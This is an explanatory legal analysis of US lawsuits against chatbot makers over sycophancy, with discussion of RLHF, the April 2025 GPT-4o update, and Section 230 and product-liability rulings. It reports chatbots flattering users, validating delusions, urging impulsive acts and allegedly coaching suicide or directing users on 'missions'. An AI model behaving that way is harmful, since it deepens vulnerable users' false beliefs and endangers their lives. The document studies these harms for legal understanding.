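# Tort liability for psychological harm and the incentive to make chatbots less sycophantic

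## Sycophantic chatbots and the lawsuits over them

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets people sue for money when someone wrongfully harms them. Since October 2024, people in the United States have used it against the companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. Most of these plaintiffs are users who say that long conversations left them delusional or dependent, or relatives of users who died. They blame, among other features, what AI researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. State attorneys general have since sued as well. If these companies have to pay for such harm, they gain a financial reason to make their models less sycophantic, but they may find it cheaper to post a warning and leave the model as it is.

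Sycophancy can be a nuisance or a hazard. In one invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a weak poem he wrote for a colleague's retirement party, and the chatbot tells him it is moving and needs no changes. No one is harmed. In a second invented example, a user writes that his neighbors are signaling to each other with their porch lights, that his sister thinks he is imagining it, and that he has stopped taking her calls. The chatbot replies that he notices what other people overlook and is right to keep his distance from anyone who dismisses him. Both replies please the user at the expense of accuracy, but the second user has also lost a check on a false belief, and each further message can strengthen it. A user's growing confidence in a false belief as a chatbot keeps confirming it over a conversation is called delusional spiraling.

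A sycophantic model changes its answer when the user hints at a preferred one. Researchers therefore often test for sycophancy by asking a question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's opinion attached, and comparing the answers. A model that gives everyone the same wrong date is inaccurate but not sycophantic. Warmth alone is not sycophancy either, since a reply can be kind and still disagree.

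### How training on approval produces agreement

Developers can make a chatbot sycophantic without intending to. They first train a model to predict how text continues, using a vast body of writing. This gives the model fluency and knowledge but no consistent way of treating users. To turn it into an assistant, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from those choices to score any answer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Because people tend to approve of being told they are right, this process can train the chatbot to agree with users more often.

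Training can turn raters' mild preference for agreement into a strong habit in a chatbot. The standard reward model assumes that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is an answer's score. If raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 60% of the time when two answers have equal merit, agreement adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, to an answer's score. Training raises the chatbot's scores, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to its starting behavior. At the mathematical optimum, the odds of one answer over another equal the starting odds multiplied by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). If β is 0.1 and the chatbot began indifferent between the two answers, the raters' 60–40 preference becomes odds of about 58 to 1 in favor of agreeing. This figure is not an estimate of any actual chatbot's behavior, because real training usually stops short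 of the optimum and other training signals counteract the push toward agreement.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, reported in 2023 that in a large set of human comparisons, whether an answer matched the user's stated beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. People sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and reward models sometimes scored the sycophantic answer higher.

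User approval still matters after a model is released. Developers collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and run A/B tests, in which they give groups of users different versions of a model and compare the responses. Users who enjoy a conversation are more likely to come back and to renew a subscription, so an agreeable model may look better on each measure and earn more. In experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in 2025, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. Stated willingness to return is weaker evidence than actual behavior, but developers rarely publish their data on use and spending. The commercial incentive to flatter also has limits, because a business that pays for code review wants to hear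 about the bugs, and flattery can put off users who notice it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Over the following weekend, users posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising absurd business plans and applauding people who had stopped taking their medication. In a post-mortem on May 2, OpenAI wrote that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

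OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could sometimes make sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

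Testing did not stop OpenAI from releasing the sycophantic version. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the new version, so the user approval that had skewed the training also served as evidence that the model was fit to release. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, and it gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' concerns, which it later said was the wrong decision.

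OpenAI withdrew the update after roughly four days in full service. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

The plaintiffs have to argue that GPT-4o was dangerous in its ordinary versions too, not only during the four days the sycophantic update was live. Adam Raine, whose parents brought the first suit against OpenAI, died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the update, and other plaintiffs describe harm that came months after OpenAI withdrew it. The update does help them show knowledge, because from the end of April 2025 OpenAI could hardly claim not to know that its models could behave this way. This helps plaintiffs who were injured later more than it helps the Raines.

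### What a plaintiff has to prove, and when

The man with the suspicious neighbors could sue under several legal theories. One is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. His lawyers would have to show that the developer owed him a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused an injury for which the law allows recovery. The evidence would concern what the company knew, what it tested, and how it reacted to complaints.

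Under strict product liability, the seller of a defective product pays for the harm that the defect causes, however careful the seller was. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its own design, as when one bottle has a cracked neck. This theory is of little use to the plaintiffs, who object to the model that OpenAI meant to ship. They rely instead on design defect, a flaw in the design itself that every unit shares and that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. They also claim failure to warn, which is liability for not telling users of a danger that the seller knew or should have known of and that users would not recognize. A plaintiff can plead each of these two theories as both negligence and strict liability, but the strict versions are available only against products. That limit matters because OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software-based service",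 as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes.

Compensatory damages cover losses such as medical bills, lost earnings, and a family's loss of a person's company and support. Punitive damages may be added to punish and deter. To get them in California, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, whereas an ordinary claim needs only to be more likely true than not. After a death, relatives can sue for their own loss (wrongful death), and the estate can pursue the claim the dead person would have had (a survival action). Plaintiffs may also ask for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization that represents many of the plaintiffs, says that one of the November 2025 suits seeks both money and an injunction. An injunction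 could directly require a change to the product, whereas damages only make the existing product more expensive to offer.

A suit begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's allegations and the legal claims based on them. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss or, in California's courts, a demurrer. In either case, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim, so a plaintiff who wins this pleading-stage ruling has not yet proved anything. In discovery, each side must then hand over documents and make witnesses available for questioning under oath. In a case about training decisions, discovery would bring out internal test results and messages. Either party may then seek summary judgment, a ruling that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Few cases get as far as trial, verdict and appeal. The parties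 can settle at any point, and a settlement leaves no ruling on the disputed law.

### The cases

The list below covers the main lawsuits up to early December 2026. In it, "tort" means some combination of negligence, strict product liability and wrongful death.

| Case | Start | Court | Alleged harm | Law | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | October 2024 | Federal, Middle District of Florida | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Tort; Florida consumer protection | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss, May 2025; settlement, January 2026 |
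| Raine v. OpenAI | August 26, 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Tort; California unfair competition | Part of JCCP 5431 |
| Seven suits against OpenAI | November 6, 2025 | Superior courts, Los Angeles and San Francisco | Four deaths; delusions in three surviving users | Tort; California unfair competition | Part of JCCP 5431 |
| First County Bank v. OpenAI (Adams estate) | December 11, 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | Killing of a woman by her son | Tort; California unfair competition | Part of JCCP 5431 |
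| Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation | December 29, 2025 | Federal, Northern District of California | Suicide of the same son | Tort; California unfair competition | Judge refused to defer to the state case, April 2026 |
| Gavalas v. Google | March 4, 2026 | Federal, San Jose | Suicide of a 36-year-old | Wrongful death | Complaint |
| Florida v. OpenAI | June 2026 | State court | Concerns similar to those of the eight states | Many of the same claims as the eight states | Complaint |
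| Eight states v. OpenAI | October 14, 2026 | One state court in each | False assurances of safety; risks to children | Mainly consumer protection | Complaints |
| Texas v. OpenAI and Sam Altman | October 23, 2026 | State court | Harmful advice; addiction in children | Consumer protection | Complaint |

*Garcia* was the first of these lawsuits. In May 2025 the judge dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but allowed the wrongful-death claim, other tort claims and a claim under Florida's consumer-protection statute to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury will hear the case and no appeals court will review the order. The order remains the best-known American ruling on whether such claims can proceed.

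The California suits form the largest group of cases against OpenAI. Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve of them as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431 (JCCP 5431) in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated February 3. Coordination puts one judge in charge of cases from several counties, but each plaintiff keeps a separate claim and would have to prove a separate injury. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank, which sues for the estate of Suzanne Adams, opposed it. The immediate effect was delay, because Judge Murphy halted all challenges to the pleadings until the proceeding had its own trial judge. He also took OpenAI's separate request for a stay off the calendar as moot and designated the First Appellate District to review the coordinated cases. That designation could matter later because a published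 opinion from a California court of appeal binds every trial court in the state, while a trial judge's ruling on a demurrer does not bind other courts.

According to the lawyers' petition for coordination, all eight cases then before the court concern GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. The plaintiffs in all eight object to the same features: persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a push toward longer conversations and availability at any hour. In four of the cases they also argue negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute can itself establish carelessness, and cite California's criminal ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces the petition in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* and reminds readers that it is a partisan document. The petition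 is also inconsistent in places, giving one dead man's age as 32 on one page and 26 on another. Because sycophancy is only one of the features listed, a jury could find for a plaintiff without deciding whether sycophancy was the defect.

On October 14, 2026, Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits that they expect to join the coordinated proceeding. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), the plaintiffs include the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide, and two adults, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT brought on psychosis from which they are recovering. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman as of December 1. It still described whether ChatGPT is a product or a service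 as a central question in the proceeding, so apparently no ruling on a demurrer had settled it.

*Lyons* and the Adams case arose from the same deaths. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reported that her estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in state court, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. His own estate sued in federal court, alleging that the chatbot's sycophancy and memory deepened his psychosis. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case under the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court stand aside for a parallel state case in exceptional circumstances. He refused on April 13, 2026. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026),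 he reasoned that the state case might not resolve everything, because a failure-to-warn claim depends on the particular risk, and what OpenAI knew about the risk of violence toward others could differ from what it knew about the risk of self-harm. The order denied a motion to dismiss, as counsel for Soelberg's estate describe it, but Judge Seeborg decided only which court would hear the dispute. He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether the allegations state a valid claim.

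Some newer complaints only partly fit the definition of sycophancy. Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that Google's Gemini took on a persona his son had never asked for, called itself his wife, sent him on armed "missions" near Miami's airport and finally coached him toward suicide (Bloomberg Government, *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, 2026). Google replied that Gemini had identified itself as an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. Habib's father likewise alleges that ChatGPT raised dark philosophical ideas unprompted. Introducing a delusion is different from agreeing with one, even if the same training on approval causes both. Making a model contradict its users more often might not have been enough to prevent what these two families describe.

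Chatbot makers have also been sued over violence against strangers. A woman sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which she alleges ChatGPT encouraged. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

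The states are suing under consumer-protection statutes, which forbid deceptive or unfair business practices. A state enforcing such a statute can generally seek civil penalties and injunctions without having to prove that a particular resident was injured, the hardest part of a private suit. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in October. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company called its products safe without good grounds. They cite sycophancy as evidence that it set out to manipulate users and build dependency. The complaints also cover much else, from bad tax advice to the collection of children's data, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Texas followed nine days later with claims under its own consumer-protection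 laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

Private plaintiffs also use such statutes, but mostly to supplement their tort claims. California's Unfair Competition Law, which the plaintiffs in the San Francisco proceeding invoke, allows them restitution and injunctions but not damages. Deception and design-defect claims give developers considerably different incentives. A company facing only a deception claim can reduce its exposure by toning down its statements about safety without changing the model, while a design-defect claim targets the model itself.

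Most of these arguments are familiar to the lawyers making them. The Social Media Victims Law Center, co-counsel in many of the private suits, began in 2021 with cases over social media and young people's mental health. Bernard and Hendrix point out that many of the states' allegations are similar to those that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled in August 2026.

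## How courts treated recommendation algorithms in social media cases

Plaintiffs in the social media cases had to overcome Section 230, the 1996 US statute under which online services are generally not liable as publishers of content that others provide. They argued that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube are badly designed, regardless of what anyone posts on them. Some courts accepted this argument and others rejected it. The courts' reasoning matters for chatbots because it depended on who wrote the harmful words and what the company did with them.

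### What Section 230 protects

The defense has three conditions. The company must provide an interactive computer service, such as a website or an app. The plaintiff's claim must treat the company as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that information must come from someone else. Congress passed the statute after courts had held that services that removed some offensive posts were liable for the ones they missed. As Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2026) recounted for the Ninth Circuit, those decisions gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. The Ninth Circuit hears federal appeals from California and eight other western states, so its reading of the statute governs the federal suits against OpenAI and Google in California.

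Companies usually meet the first condition easily. For the second, judges consider the duty the company allegedly broke rather than the name of the claim, and ask what the company would have had to do to comply. If it could have complied only by reviewing, removing or rearranging users' posts, the claim treats it as a publisher, even if the plaintiff calls the feed a defective product.

The third condition concerns authorship, for which courts usually look to *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The site required people looking for a roommate to answer questions about matters such as their sex and sexual orientation, and also gave them an open comment box. The Ninth Circuit held that the company could be liable for the questions, because it had written them and required answers, but not for what users typed in the box. A company loses its protection if it contributes materially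 to what makes the content unlawful, which takes more than offering a neutral tool that people can use well or badly.

Recommendation algorithms are hard to classify under this scheme. Ranking posts resembles publishing, since a newspaper editor also decides what to print and where to put it. But a feed selects posts separately for each user, often by predicting what will keep that person watching, and some judges regard that selection as the company's own conduct or even its own speech.

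### Rulings for the platforms

In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their relatives argued that Facebook's algorithms had brought Hamas's posts to people likely to welcome them. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that arranging and distributing other people's posts is publishing, even when an algorithm does it. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part, arguing that Facebook delivers its own message when it suggests a friend or a group. Other judges have since built on his dissent.

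Two later cases concerned mass shootings. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor killed in the 2015 church shooting in Charleston, South Carolina, alleged that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalize the gunman. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claims and that they would have failed anyway, because she had not plausibly alleged that Facebook's conduct was a proximate cause of the killings. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a New York appeals court voted three to two to dismiss similar claims over the 2022 shooting at a Buffalo supermarket.

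The Ninth Circuit also ruled for the platform in April 2026, although all three judges thought their court had stretched the statute too far. Two Rohingya women had sued Meta on behalf of a proposed class, seeking at least $150 billion. They alleged that an algorithm Facebook adopted in 2009 had contributed to the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar by promoting the posts that drew the most reactions. Judge Ryan Nelson, writing for the panel, illustrated the theory with a user who posts a recipe for fish curry and then an inflammatory falsehood about the Rohingya. The falsehood gets more likes and angry comments, so the algorithm shows it to more people, and the user learns to write more posts like it.

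The panel held that this was still a claim about what users had written. Facebook's algorithm boosted anything that people reacted to and did not single out anti-Rohingya posts, so Meta had not contributed to what made them unlawful. The trial judge had dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs filed too late. Eric Goldman, a law professor who favors a broad reading of Section 230, pointed out in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* (2026) that her order did not mention the statute.

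In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), Judges Nelson and Berzon each wrote separately to criticize the precedents they had just applied. Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would limit "publisher" to traditional activities such as deciding whether to print, withdraw or alter something. In her view, suggesting content and contacts to people is closer to the work of a matchmaker or recruiter. She urged the Ninth Circuit to rehear the issue en banc, before 11 judges, because a three-judge panel cannot overturn the circuit's precedents. Nelson agreed that the court had gone wrong but wanted to wait for a case about a modern, personalized algorithm. He also doubted that the plaintiffs would gain much from a narrower Section 230, because he was skeptical that Facebook is a "product".

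The plaintiffs asked for an en banc hearing in May, according to MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*. Meta opposed it, as Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reported. Six months later, on November 3, another Ninth Circuit panel still applied the old precedents in *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), a case about sex trafficking on Instagram. The judges threw out the claims about Instagram's algorithms, its lack of age checks and its lack of warnings. They revived one design claim, that Meta gave users no adequate way to report trafficking, because Meta could improve its reporting tools without necessarily monitoring posts. The decision is unpublished and does not bind later panels, but it suggests that federal plaintiffs in California should not count on a change in the law.

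### Rulings for the plaintiffs

Plaintiffs place the most hope in the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat had a filter that displayed how fast the user was moving. Parents whose sons died in a car that left the road at more than 100 miles per hour alleged that young users believed Snap would reward them for reaching that speed. The court let the claim go ahead because Snap had built the filter and could have removed it without changing anything users posted. The alleged danger was that the filter encouraged speeding, whether or not anyone saw the resulting picture.

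That reasoning helps plaintiffs who sue over a feature that is harmful in itself. It helps less when they object to a feed, since a feed with no posts would harm no one. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), TikTok's algorithm had recommended videos of a dangerous "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it. The Third Circuit reasoned that a platform's selection of videos is its own expressive activity. Section 230 protects a company only against liability for information that someone else provides, so it did not cover TikTok's own recommendations. This directly conflicts with the Ninth Circuit's view that recommendations are tools for spreading other people's content.

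The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court found a third way around the statute on April 10, 2026. It was the first state high court to consider Section 230 in a suit over young people's addiction to social media, according to CP24's *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts, court rules* (2026). The state's attorney general objected to four groups of features on Instagram:

- notifications, of which about 40 types are on by default;
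- endless scrolling, and videos that play one after another;
- posts and live streams that soon disappear;
- rewards at unpredictable intervals, including a deliberate delay before new posts appear.

In *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court unanimously concluded that Section 230 covers harm from the content users supply. The state was complaining about harm from Meta's own conduct, namely features that allegedly exploit children's psychology and assurances that Instagram was safe. Under the court's reasoning, it does not matter that the features deliver other people's posts, as long as the posts' content is not the source of the harm.

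The Massachusetts high court ruled only at the pleading stage and left Meta's free-speech defense for later, as Volokh (2026) notes in *Massachusetts High Court*. But its reading of Section 230 is far more favorable to plaintiffs than the Ninth Circuit's. Goldman complains in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* that the ruling severely limits, and may eliminate, the statute in Massachusetts.

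MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026) reported in August that Meta had asked the US Supreme Court to review the Massachusetts decision. Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) also raises Section 230 in a case from Nevada. The Court had earlier taken a case about YouTube's recommendations, *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), but decided it without ruling on Section 230.

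### What *Moody* left open

Both *Anderson* and the critics on the Ninth Circuit rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about the First Amendment. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The majority wrote that a platform makes expressive choices when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to display and in what order, even if an algorithm carries out the decision. A state that orders it to choose differently may therefore violate its freedom of speech.

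The majority in *Moody* said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond only to how people behave online, giving them what they appear to want without regard to any content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring, doubted that such an algorithm expresses anything on the platform's behalf. She also asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it hands the decision to an AI tool. Plaintiffs in the addiction cases describe the feeds in similar terms, as systems designed to hold attention without expressing an editorial view, so *Moody* does not settle whether those feeds are protected speech.

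How the First Amendment and Section 230 fit together is also unsettled. Under *Anderson*, a recommendation that is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment is also its own content under Section 230. Nelson found this sensible but acknowledged that neither the Supreme Court nor his own court had decided the question. This reading can also hurt plaintiffs, because a company that loses Section 230 protection for its own speech can then claim First Amendment protection for it. The majority in *Patterson* reasoned that Section 230 would bar the claims if the feeds were other people's content, and the First Amendment would bar them if the feeds were the platforms' own. For the plaintiffs to win, a court has to find that at least some of what a feed does is neither other people's content nor the platform's own speech.

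### Two rulings in 2023

Thousands of young users, parents and school districts have sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles handles the California state cases together, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland does the same for the federal ones. In the fall of 2023, they ruled within five weeks of each other on largely the same allegations but divided them up differently.

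Judge Kuhl held in October that social media platforms are not "products" under product liability law, which ended the strict liability claims. She let the plaintiffs continue with claims of ordinary negligence and a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed the risks. She found that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred the negligence claim, because the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that design features harmed them independently of anything they saw on the platforms.

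She did not sort the acceptable features from the unacceptable ones at that stage because, under California procedure, a demurrer can defeat only a whole claim. If some of the alleged facts support negligence, the entire negligence claim survives. A defendant who wants to remove part of a claim has to file a motion to strike. The same rules apply to the coordinated ChatGPT cases, so OpenAI could not use a demurrer to cut sycophancy out of a negligence claim that also rests on persistent memory.

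In November 2023, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected both sides' "all or nothing" positions on Section 230 in *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction*. The companies had argued that it barred every product claim, and the plaintiffs had argued that it barred none. She asked instead whether a company could fix each alleged defect without changing how it published other people's posts. A company could offer better parental controls or make accounts easier to delete without affecting those posts, so Section 230 did not bar those claims. Adding an end to an endless feed would mean showing fewer posts, so Section 230 barred that claim. She then applied product law to the remaining features, asking whether each was comparable to a tangible product rather than whether the whole platform was a product.

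Courts reached different results. In the table, "allowed" means only that Section 230 did not stop the claim, and a dash means the court did not rule on the feature in the decisions described here.

| Alleged defect | Judge Gonzalez Rogers, 2023 | Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, 2026 | Ninth Circuit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless feed, autoplay | Barred | Allowed | – |
| Posts that disappear | Barred | Allowed | – |
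| Ranking posts by engagement | Barred | – | Barred |
| Weak age checks | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Poor tools for reporting abuse | Allowed | – | Allowed in November |
| Filters that alter appearance | Allowed | – | – |

Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed a claim over missing age checks because a company that knows a user's age could notify the parents without affecting anyone's posts. The Ninth Circuit, however, treated age checks at sign-up as part of deciding who may publish. A lawyer could describe the same missing feature either way, and whether the claim survives can depend on the description.

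Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that Section 230 did not cover Snapchat's notifications about the trophies and other awards it gives frequent users, because Snap had created the notifications itself. But she held that the First Amendment barred liability for when and how often a company sends such notifications, since the only remedy would be to make it speak less or at different times.

### The K.G.M. trial

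A young woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. brought the first of the California cases to reach a jury. She said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this led to depression, anxiety and a distorted view of her body. It was a bellwether trial, in which one of many similar cases is tried early to help both sides judge what the rest may be worth.

The companies first asked Judge Kuhl for summary judgment, which she refused in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *P.F. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Meta wanted separate rulings on 20 injuries, features and warnings, but she declined to split up the claims that way. Meta also argued that endless scrolling only led K.G.M. to content, and that Section 230 protects content. Judge Kuhl held that a feature can itself cause harm even if it works by keeping someone watching. K.G.M. had testified that endless scrolling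 harmed her, and the jury had to decide whether design or content was responsible. On *Moody*, the judge reasoned that endless scrolling is unlike an editor's selection because it affects how people use a platform regardless of what the posts say.

TikTok and Snap settled before the trial began. Meta and YouTube went to verdict in March 2026. For each company the jurors filled out a form with the same seven questions. The first two concerned negligence: whether the company was negligent in the design or operation of its platform, and whether this was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M. The other five concerned warnings:

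- Did the company know, or should it have known, that its platform was likely to be dangerous to a minor who used it in a foreseeable way?
- Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realize the danger?
- Did it fail to warn adequately?
- Would a reasonable company have given a warning or instructions?
- Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in causing the harm?

The jury answered yes to all seven questions on each of the Los Angeles County Superior Court's two forms, *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). The votes were 10 to 2, and California requires nine of twelve jurors for a civil verdict. The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It added $3 million in punitive damages, according to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction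 lawsuits*.

The jury answered yes to the only question on the verdict form that mentions negligent design, so some summaries are wrong to state that it found none. That question covers "design or operation" together, so the answer does not show how much weight the jurors gave to each. The jurors also did not have to name a feature, so Meta learned from the verdict that it was liable for Instagram, but not whether it would have won had it removed endless scrolling or sent fewer notifications. The form has no question about a defective product or a safer alternative design because Judge Kuhl had already removed the strict liability claims.

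On June 9, 2026, Judge Kuhl denied the companies' motions for a new trial. She wrote that Section 230 does not address their design choices and that the jury had been told repeatedly not to consider content, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Google said it would appeal, and Meta said it expected a higher court to overturn the ruling. That appeal could matter more for chatbots than the verdict, because a published opinion would bind the judge in the ChatGPT cases. In August, Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026) reported about 3,300 similar cases in the California proceeding and more than 3,000 in federal court.

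### What the Ninth Circuit decided in August 2026

On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed appeals by Meta and TikTok in the federal litigation because the companies had appealed too early. The companies must still face thousands of lawsuits, but the court did not decide whether Section 230 protects addictive design.

In federal court, a party can normally appeal only after a final judgment. A narrow exception covers rulings that settle an important question separate from the merits and that no later appeal could effectively correct. For example, an official who is immune from suit has a right not to stand trial, and an appeal after the trial would come too late to protect it. Meta claimed the same kind of right under Section 230. Nguyen rejected the claim, holding that the statute provides a defense to liability but no right to avoid a trial. She wrote that Congress knows how to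 grant immunity from suit in plain words and did not do so in Section 230.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers's distinctions between features therefore stand, though either side can challenge them once a case ends. She had left some of them open, telling the parties that she was skeptical of the failure-to-warn theories but would allow them "for now" because the law was changing.

The ruling does make the defense less useful. A company that loses a motion to dismiss in the Ninth Circuit will usually have to go through discovery and perhaps a trial before an appeals court considers Section 230. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that small services cannot afford this and will remove lawful posts to avoid being sued. State courts follow their own rules on the timing of appeals, and the Massachusetts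 court allowed Meta to appeal immediately. The August ruling would therefore apply to the federal suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate if OpenAI raised Section 230 there, but not to the coordinated state cases in San Francisco.

### From ranking posts to writing answers

Suppose the man who suspects his neighbors had found support for his theory in a stranger's Facebook post that the algorithm put at the top of his feed. Under *Doe 1*, a federal court in California would dismiss his claim against Meta, because a stranger wrote the post and Meta only ranked it. If he reads the same thing in a chatbot's reply, the text was generated by the developer's own model. The rulings for the platforms all depend on someone else having written the content. A chatbot developer will have trouble identifying such a person, although courts may still have to decide whether Section 230 covers generated text.

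Chatbot training resembles the feedback loop alleged in the Rohingya case. Facebook allegedly rewarded inflammatory posts with attention, which led people to write more of them, much as developers reward answers that users like, which leads the model to produce more of them. But Facebook's rewards influenced people who remained free to post something else, while a developer's rewards alter the system that writes the text. It would therefore be much harder for a developer to argue that its system is a neutral tool.

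Failure-to-warn claims may also be stronger against a chatbot company. The Ninth Circuit rejected the one against Instagram because Meta, as a publisher of other people's posts, had no duty to warn of what users might do to one another. That reasoning does not apply to a danger that comes from the company's own model.

The argument that won the K.G.M. case is harder to apply to sycophancy. Her lawyers could ask the jury to ignore every post she had seen and judge only the scrolling, the autoplay and the notifications. Plaintiffs can treat some chatbot features this way, such as availability at any hour or prompts to keep talking, but not sycophancy, which lies in the content of the answers. Jurors told to disregard that content could not find that the answers were sycophantic. A plaintiff who centers the case on sycophancy therefore gives the developer a stronger First Amendment argument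 than Meta had over endless scrolling. Judge Gonzalez Rogers's treatment of Snap's awards illustrates the risk, because the First Amendment protected the messages that fell outside Section 230.

Plaintiffs could reply by citing *Moody*, in which the Supreme Court did not rule on feeds that give people what they appear to want. A model that agrees with each user because agreement earned approval in training resembles such a feed. A developer would find it awkward to defend that behavior as an expression of its own views, particularly if it has said publicly that it never intended the model to flatter people.

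Judge Kuhl's view that a platform is not a product and Judge Nelson's similar doubts could also apply to chatbots, since neither depends on who wrote the words. K.G.M. won without relying on product liability law, so OpenAI could still be liable even if it persuaded a court that ChatGPT is a service. But the plaintiffs would then have to prove that the company had been careless.

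## Whether a chatbot is a product and its answers are speech

Strict liability for design defects and failure to warn applies only to products, and American law has no single definition of a product. Judges often start from section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. Section 19 defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption." Other things, such as electricity, count if people distribute and use them in much the same way as tangible goods, but services do not. The European Union avoided the problem by including software in its definition of a product.

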